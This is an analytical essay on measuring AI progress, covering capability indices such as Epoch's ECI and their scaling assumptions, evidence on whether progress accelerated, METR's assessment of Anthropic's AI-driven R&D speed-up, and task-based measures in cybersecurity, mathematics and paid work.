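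Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor after adjusting for differences such as who had submitted them. The new ranking correlated with the original leaderboard at 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. Like Epoch's results, this suggests that a single ranking is fairly good at separating strong models from weak ones but poor at picking the best.

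A different approach is to define the abilities in advance. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) started with 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above, with a written description and examples for each level. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings agreed on by five people. They then tested 15 models and defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher.

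Zhou and colleagues illustrate what a profile of abilities adds to an average. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25, so comparing averages would predict success. Comparing each scale separately predicts failure, because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2.

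The ADeLe Team trained a separate predictor for each model, using the questions' demands. The team reports that the predictor for GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. A predictor that gave every question the model's average score would get 0.5. From the profiles, the team also found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models gain most in logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

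These abilities don't depend on which other models took the test, and they depend little on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of one set of science questions right, which put its ability at 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would cut its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The published results come from older models and cover only text. No one has yet shown whether the 18 scales can predict the success of current agents on long projects.

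### What the general factor depends on

The best argument for one dimension is that it needs little data. Six scores are enough to place a model roughly on one scale, but estimating four abilities from six scores leaves almost no data to check the estimates. Because the table is missing many scores, a simple index that is slightly wrong can predict them better than a detailed one that fits noise.

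The main argument against it is that the factor depends on which models and benchmarks researchers include. *Quantifying construct validity* reviews studies by Burnell and colleagues, by Ilić and Gignac, and by Ruan and colleagues. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) adds another analysis. The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable:

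| Study | Data | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 34 tasks | 33% of the shared variation, with two other factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 7 benchmarks | About 80% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |

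The ADeLe Team gives a good reason for the disagreement. Factor analysis can only find abilities that vary between the models in the sample. If every current model can write grammatical English, grammar won't appear as a factor, however important it is. Nor will an ability that every model lacks. Psychologists can wait decades for better tests because human abilities have a stable structure, but the population of AI models changes every few months.

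The choice of tests matters just as much. A strong single factor may only show that benchmark designers keep testing similar things, which is how *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets its own 75%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on their index, even with the same models. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field.

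### Why a general factor doesn't fix the distances

Suppose one dimension were enough, and all benchmarks agreed perfectly about all models. That still wouldn't give the scale equal intervals, as four imaginary models show:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 1, squared | Test 2, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 36 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |

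The first component explains 100% of the variation in both the original and the squared scores, even though the steps from A to D are equal in the original scores and grow in the ratio 3 to 5 to 7 in the squared ones. The general factor's share of the variation measures how well results on different tests agree, and those results can agree whatever the spacing.

IQ is the most familiar example. Psychologists have more than a century of evidence for a general factor in human intelligence, but they set the size of an IQ point by convention, fitting scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ for this reason, and notes that going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

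More dimensions don't solve this problem either. The four-axis index uses an S-shaped curve much like Epoch's, so its distances also depend on the choice of curve. Zhou and colleagues' levels depend on written descriptions, and moving from level 2 to level 3 in logical reasoning is not necessarily as large a gain as moving from level 3 to level 4.

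## Testing whether progress has accelerated

The best-studied claim about a change of pace is that AI progress sped up in 2024. Four analyses published between late 2025 and September 2026 found that the frontier on Epoch's scale had begun to rise about twice as fast. Their results differ much more on when this happened and what shape it took. All four also rely on the disputed distances between scores on that scale.

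### Looking for a bend

Ho and colleagues made the first estimate in the paper that introduced the index's method. They found that the frontier had risen 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before.

In December 2025 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer data. It started with 149 models from the previous four years, kept the 17 points at which a model set a new record, and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, an 85% speed-up. On METR's time horizon, progress sped up by 40%, with the breakpoint in October 2024.

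Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters as well as poor fit. The evidence favoured two lines by 13.5 to 1 on the more lenient criterion and by 5.7 to 1 on the stricter one. Epoch also resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, and two lines scored better in about 90% of the samples on the lenient criterion and 80% on the stricter one.

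That is decent evidence that one straight line is the wrong description, but the size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. The 90% interval for the size runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Some pre-2023 scores are very uncertain, although Epoch reports that leaving out those years doesn't change its conclusions much. Epoch also didn't compare a bent line with a smooth exponential curve, so progress might have been speeding up gradually all along.

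### False alarms

A method that looks for accelerations will sometimes find one in data that contains none. Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data to measure how often this happens, and found an average false alarm rate of 38%.

This limits how much evidence a detection provides. Even if the method never misses a real acceleration, a detection is only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, times as likely when progress has sped up as when it hasn't. It would therefore raise the estimated probability of an acceleration from 50% to about 72%. The increase would be smaller if the method sometimes misses real accelerations.

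The 38% false alarm rate applies to that method, not to Epoch's later analyses, which use different tests. Neither the December analysis nor the one that followed reports its own false alarm rate. Resampling doesn't provide one, because it measures how much a result depends on particular models, not how often the procedure would detect acceleration when progress was steady.

### Eight curves and four metrics

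The next analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), judged curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

Epoch tried eight curves. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The others were a line with at most one bend, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and four smooth curves that steepen at different rates.

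Epoch fitted the curves to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. For the time horizon, acceleration means that the doubling time has shortened.

Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines before and after reasoning models appeared, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so the data can't show whether progress switched once to a faster steady pace or is still accelerating.

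If companies start releasing models more often, a series of records has more points in recent years, which can look like faster progress. To guard against this, Epoch also ran a version of the analysis in which it drew a line between successive records and used the line's value for each day, so extra releases carried no extra weight. The main conclusions stayed the same.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not recently trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone unnoticed. The three metrics that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily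 train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

Even when measured by time horizon, the speed-up may have been temporary. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes the horizon for 80% success as nearly stagnating after GPT-4, then rising in a rapid burst, and returning to its earlier slope after o3. Such a burst could make up for a slow period without raising the long-run pace.

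### A jump that looks like an earlier bend

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted the two separate lines to the current index. It used 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. This analysis produced the figures of 6 and 14 points a year.

On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line is at 137.3, which is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line at 132.6. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the older pace.

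This probably explains the date of April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. The December method only allowed lines that meet, so it could not represent a jump. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A method that can only fit bends will therefore tend to represent a jump in September as a bend several months earlier. The December interval for the date ended in August 2024, before o1-preview came out.

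A jump could come from a single invention that made models better at many tasks at once, while a steeper slope means that something has kept progress faster ever since. Around the time of the speed-up, developers began to use more computing power when models answer, to train models more heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), and to have models write out their reasoning. Epoch can't say which of these changes was responsible.

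### Whether the ruler changed

Critics who question the distances between scores on the index attribute the apparent acceleration partly to changes in the benchmarks. From 2024 onwards, benchmark designers released many new tests, mostly of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at.

Suppose that models' knowledge has always grown by 6 points a year and their reasoning by 14. An index that relied on knowledge tests until 2024 and on reasoning tests afterwards would show the rate of progress more than doubling, although neither ability had started improving faster.

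The index's benchmarks do seem to have changed. The slopes of those released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep if the fit omits its penalty for extreme values.

METR's tasks may have a similar join. The easiest are single steps in software work, and most of the others are longer projects with many steps. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a project that needs ten such steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement will therefore raise the total score faster once models have mastered the single steps and started to pass the projects. METR's raw scores do start to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out. If the change in tasks is the reason, the time horizon doesn't independently confirm the acceleration on Epoch's index, because the tests behind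 both measures changed at about the same point.

The critics themselves call this evidence far from conclusive. Steeper slopes don't distort the index on their own, because Epoch's formula estimates a slope for each benchmark. The same pattern would appear if the scale were sound and designers had begun to write tests that better separate models of similar ability. It could also come from the choice of models, because most of those Epoch has scored are recent, with scores around 150. On a much easier or harder benchmark, nearly all of them are close to the ceiling or the floor, where a steep slope is hard to detect.

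The refits in which Ho and colleagues left out random benchmarks can't show whether the apparent acceleration is real or an artifact of the scale, because random removal leaves the mix of old and new tests roughly unchanged. A better check would be to run 2023 models on 2025 reasoning tests, and 2025 models on older tests they haven't saturated. If the older models were already improving quickly on the reasoning tests, the apparent acceleration would be an artifact of the scale.

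Of the four metrics, WeirdML comes closest to such a check, because it is the only one that Epoch or METR did not assemble from several collections of tasks. It is also the only one that shows no acceleration. This somewhat supports the critics, though the support would be stronger if WeirdML had a longer record from before September 2024.

### Comparing speeds at the same level

Researchers could compare how fast the frontiers of reasoning and non-reasoning models were improving when each reached the same capability level. The ratio of the two speeds doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, so this comparison works at any level that both frontiers have passed through.

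In Epoch AI's September data, the scores of record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models hardly overlap. The weakest of the reasoning models is o1-mini at 136.6, and the strongest of the non-reasoning models is GPT-4.5 at 137.6. The overlap is one point, while the 90% interval around each of these two scores is about five points wide.

The period when non-reasoning and reasoning models overlapped can prove little, because a single pair of releases can give almost any rate of improvement. The step up to GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, covered 1.8 points in 22 days, or 30 points a year, while the step between the reasoning models o1-mini and o1 works out to 23 points a year. This difference does not show that non-reasoning models were improving faster.

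The comparison of 14 points with 6 is therefore mostly between different parts of the scale. The non-reasoning models rose from 126 to 138, and the reasoning models from 137 to 162. If each point above 137 represented a little less than half as much capability as a point below it, progress within each group would have been equally fast. Nobody has shown that the scale is that uneven, but comparing the two frontiers can't rule it out.

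The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, whose models began improving faster, overtook the others and became the frontier. Anthropic's models show no such acceleration in 2024, but their rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025.

This is hard to explain if the apparent acceleration comes only from a stretched scale. If the scale were stretched above 137, every developer's progress should seem to speed up once its models pass that level, and Anthropic's should have done so in early 2025. This objection isn't decisive, because the data for single developers are sparse and the new benchmarks may have suited OpenAI's models better than Anthropic's.

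OpenAI and Anthropic have since passed through many of the same levels, so their speeds can bear a real comparison. These are the first models from each company to reach four approximate levels in Epoch's data:

| Level | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 147 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | 166 days |
| About 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 109 days |
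| About 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 56 days |
| About 162 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 47 days |

OpenAI took 372 days to get from the first level to the last and Anthropic took 253, so Anthropic moved through this range about 1.5 times as fast. Stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change that figure, although errors in the scores could. Because the figure compares Anthropic with OpenAI, it doesn't show whether Anthropic's own progress has accelerated.

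The frontier can also accelerate even if no developer starts improving faster. If one company has always improved faster than another but started from further behind, the frontier will steepen when that company takes the lead. Revenue, whose unit nobody disputes, gives a similar example. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Growth in the combined revenue of frontier companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026, largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total.

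### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI developers worry that AI could speed up the research that produces better AI. Some of them look for this speedup in the slope of a capability index, so the slope now matters for decisions about safety.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI, which also covers Anthropic's unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites two of Anthropic's system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a new model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times, and a card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7 times.

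METR, an outside group, then examined the claim by studying research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it.

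The main published evidence is the slope of AECI. On METR's estimate, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The result depends a good deal on how METR did the analysis:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
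| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Including unreleased models changes the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos, its larger type of model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models don't fit that pattern. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. As with the break of 2024, part of the apparent change in slope may be a jump.

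METR relied on much more than the index. Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and staffing, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

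Outsiders therefore have only the 1.9, a ratio of the slope over a higher range of AECI after October 2025 to the slope over a lower range before it. If a point on AECI doesn't represent the same amount of progress in both ranges, the ratio could overstate or understate the acceleration. The redacted evidence may well support METR's conclusion in ways that don't depend on this, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell.

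Press reports omitted the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

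### What caused the speed-up

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025.

Nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause of the acceleration. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it, and most people attribute that speed-up to large-scale reinforcement learning. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor a year later. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic adopted the same methods later.

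An index can't separate these explanations, because both would make the line steeper. Over time, though, a new training method should raise the slope once, while help from AI should keep raising it as the models improve. METR's evidence for the larger role of AI is among the redacted material.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage its models' risks, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI's automation of research is the reason. Anthropic told investors it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who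 works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Because the threshold is a speed-up of exactly two, small differences in the estimate matter. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

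A scale with arbitrary distances can't support a distinction between 1.97 and 2. Changing the link function or adding a few coding benchmarks could shift the estimate by more than that 0.03 difference. The uncertainty from METR's choices of method spans 1.1 to 2.9, far more than the gap between Anthropic's public and private positions.

Asking staff how much faster they work avoids the index but has its own problems. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's earlier case about automated research provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and previous METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

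The size of the speed-up also feeds into estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers. Cotra treats overall capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers discover. Suppose that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the overall rate of growth, efficiency has to grow by more than twice its old rate. If c and s are the old growth rates of compute and efficiency, and r is the overall speed-up, efficiency must speed up by

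r + (r − 1) × c ÷ s.

With r = 2 and compute growing between half as fast as efficiency and equally fast, the result is 2.5 to 3, in line with Cotra's estimate. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power stays fixed, labour must speed up by the square of the efficiency gain, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because useful ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff report about 12.

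Because the efficiency speed-up is squared, the result is very sensitive to the slope of the index. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same assumptions give an efficiency speed-up of 1.6 to 1.8 times and a labour speed-up of only 2.6 to 3.2 times, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. The calculation also assumes that each AECI point corresponds to the same proportional increase in effective compute, which again treats equal distances on the index as equivalent.

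### A steady line at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own internal index was rising at a steady rate. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because the two companies may be progressing at different rates. But the difference could also come from the indexes, since each company chooses its own benchmarks and a point on one index may not represent the same amount of progress as a point on the other.

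Epoch's public index, which puts both companies on one scale, suggests that the difference is at least partly real. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks apart in February 2026, and both scored about 155. Anthropic passed 157 in May with Claude Opus 4.8, 112 days after Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind passed it in August with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 175 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of those dates doesn't depend on how much capability a point represents, but the intervals around the scores are about four points wide, so the true gap could be much larger or nonexistent.

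## Breaking a general claim into specific tasks

Arguments about whether AI progress has accelerated keep coming back to what a point on an index is worth. Many people who ask about the pace of AI have a decision to make, though, and they can often make it without the index. A hospital group that is setting its budget for computer security wants to know what attackers can now do to hospitals, and it can look for evidence of that directly. The method has four steps:

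1. State the general claim and the decision that depends on it.
2. List what people would observe if the claim were true.
3. Measure each item on the list in its own units, such as dollars, hours or successful attacks.
4. Write down, before looking at the results, which ones would count for the claim and which against it.

The last step is easy to skip, but without it almost any result can be made to fit a broad claim. Someone who is sure that AI is dangerous can attribute a year without attacks to luck, and someone who is sure it's harmless can dismiss a year full of attacks as ordinary crime. If both have to forecast the number of attacks at the start of the year, the actual count can show that one of them was wrong.

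### Is AI a major cybersecurity risk?

Nobody can answer this question by measurement as it stands, because "major" has no unit and "AI" covers the defenders' tools as well as the attackers'. Suppose the hospital group's board has to decide whether to double its security budget for 2027. That decision depends on the narrower claim that, within a year, AI will make an attack that shuts down one of its hospitals much more likely.

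Schneier, in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, presents a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that sorts security figures into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Healey recommends following trends, and starting with figures that security organisations already report. For the hospital board, the list might look like this:

| Evidence | Unit | What would support the claim | What else could explain it |
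|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models (threat) | Cost of a successful break-in | Ordinary criminals could afford it | The test network had no defenders |
| Disclosed flaws in software (vulnerability) | Flaws per year, and days until attackers use them | Attackers move faster than hospitals can install fixes | Defenders are using AI to find more flaws |
| Incidents (consequence) | Attacks that interrupt care, and days lost | More hospitals have to close wards | Hospitals have become more willing to report attacks |
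| Insurance prices (consequence) | Premium for the same cover | Premiums rise | Insurers had a bad year for other reasons |

A cost in dollars is easier to act on than a benchmark score. In July 2026, Anthropic spent $100,000 on output from its Claude Mythos Preview model to find weaknesses in cryptography (Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). A government could easily afford that, but a lone blackmailer probably couldn't. The board would want to know the cost of breaking into a hospital, where finding a flaw is only one step. If that cost fell from $100,000 to $1,000, far more people could pay it, and the board could track the change without deciding how much more capable the models had become.

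The number of disclosed flaws is harder to interpret, because it rises both when attackers find more flaws and when defenders find and fix them first. A more informative measure compares how long the group takes to install a fix with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw. If the group takes 30 days after a supplier announces a flaw, and attackers usually need 40, the group is safe from most of these attacks. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, each announcement leaves the hospitals exposed for 25 days.

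Successful attacks are closest to what the board cares about, but they provide evidence only after a hospital has closed its wards. Investigators also can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. Insurance prices are useful because insurers lose money when they misjudge the risk. But a premium covers every cause of loss and depends on competition among insurers, so it can fall in a year when the danger grows.

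The four kinds of evidence may well conflict. For example, tests could show that attacks have become cheap while premiums stay flat. The board can still decide in January to raise the budget if attackers' usual time falls below its own 30 days, whatever the other figures show. The answer to the original question might then be "yes, for organisations that install fixes slowly", which a hospital can use.

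### A count of solved problems

Mathematics suits this method better than security does, because the problems existed before the AI models and a proof is either correct or not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the previous six months, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems, more than they had resolved from 1992 through 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

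This is a good design because the ranking comes from what mathematicians had chosen to write about, so neither an AI company nor a critic of AI picked the problems. The same count for earlier years also provides a baseline. However, the ranking should use papers from before the wave of solutions, because a famous solution leads to many papers that mention the problem.

The count gives every problem the same weight, so the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved on 20 November with internal Claude models, counts the same as the hundredth problem on the list. But the main conclusion hardly depends on the weights. Each problem from the best earlier year would have to be worth eight of the recent ones for that year to match these six months.

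A fixed list runs out. At the current rate, the remaining 68 problems would last about 13 months. The count will probably start rising more slowly before then, because the problems left are likely to be harder. That wouldn't mean AI had stopped improving.

djbinder also broke the results down by type, which tests a common way of discounting them. To refute a general statement, it is enough to find one counterexample, meaning a single case in which the statement fails. Computers have long been good at searching for such cases. If most of the AI results were counterexamples, they might be evidence of tireless searching and little else. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade.

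The 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 have a similar mix. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 78 of them, or 21%, were counterexamples. djbinder's count probably includes some of the same results, so the two figures aren't fully independent, but neither supports the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

### What counts as solved, and out of how many

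A count of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If OpenAI failed on nine problems for every one it solved, the total cost per solution would be up to $20,000, and a mathematician who wanted to solve one particular problem would have had only a 10% chance of success.

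OpenAI said in its October release that it had given its model about 4,000 problems. It reported results on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech and colleagues note that 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% cover special cases. If only full solutions count, the success rate is about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%. The rate most likely fell because the problems were different, not because the models had become worse.

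OpenAI put the average computing time per result at three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures is closer to $1,000 to $11,000. That is still very cheap for a problem mathematicians had left open, but it's about eleven times the cost of the successful attempts alone.

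Partial solutions are common enough to greatly change a count of solved problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. In its 6 October edition, 238 of the 500 problems were fully open, and another 243 were open except for some special cases. Counting those special cases as successes would change the result for nearly half the list.

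The date a problem is marked as solved can also mislead. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, so a graph of status changes would exaggerate how much progress happened in that period.

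The number of problems counted as solved by AI also depends on who gets the credit. Epoch AI keeps its own list of open problems, and it used to mark a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously. It marked every collaboration as a human solution. Epoch changed this policy in September 2026, after people had solved several problems by actively directing AI. Both rules are defensible, but a trend that spans the change is meaningful only if the same rule applies to the whole period.

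### The mathematicians' reply

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they regard solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They think AI companies harm mathematics by using problems as a benchmark.

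Solving a famous math problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people could do it only by having new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now announce solutions faster than anyone can do this, so the number of solved problems may rise much faster than understanding does.

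This objection applies to the claim that mathematics as a whole is advancing many times faster than before, but not to djbinder's count, which only counts problems. Even a perfectly measured task has to connect to what people care about, and the people who know mathematics best say that this connection has weakened.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. On this view, a community can gradually come to understand what an AI system produces, as it already does with very long human proofs.

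Nguyen is probably right that this can happen, but the declaration is about whether it will. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the complaint that nobody asked OpenAI for its October results, but he still ties much of their value to people understanding them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find new uses for those ideas, including practical ones.

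Researchers could apply the same method to this disagreement. If mathematicians are absorbing the ideas in the AI proofs, later papers should use them for other problems, lecturers should start to teach them, and mathematicians who had no part in the work should be able to explain them without notes. Researchers can count each of these, though the counts will take years to build up.

### Two measures of paid work

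In late 2025, two research teams published tests of how well AI does paid work on a computer. One found that the best model's work was at least as good as an expert's almost half the time. The other found that the best AI agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, starts from economic statistics. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and, within each sector, the occupations with the highest total earnings among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. For the resulting 44 occupations, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or slides. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

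Other experts from the same occupation then compared the models' work with the human work on 220 of these tasks, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok's output sometimes included its name.

This measure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model that is exactly as good as the experts should score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties, for example, two equally good workers would each win 45% and tie 10%, so both would score 55%.

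In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development, each with the brief, the files and the freelancer's finished work. Human evaluators compared an AI agent's attempt with the freelancer's work and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the attempt. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

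| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | High-earning occupations in large sectors | Freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| What graders decide | Which piece of work is better | Whether a client would accept the work |
| Best result in the first paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Both teams tested models from 2025, so these results don't show what the latest models can do. The gap between their results is still informative, because the teams tested models of the same generation within weeks of each other.

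Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of product, since many of the freelance projects require an agent to make a 3D model or an animation and check that it looks right. Patwardhan and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in their easier material, where GPT-5 made egregious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. When they told it to turn its files into images and inspect them, the figure fell to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

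The freelance projects are also about four times as long on average, which gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. And GDPval's tasks are precisely specified, with all the context in the request. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left some of this context out.

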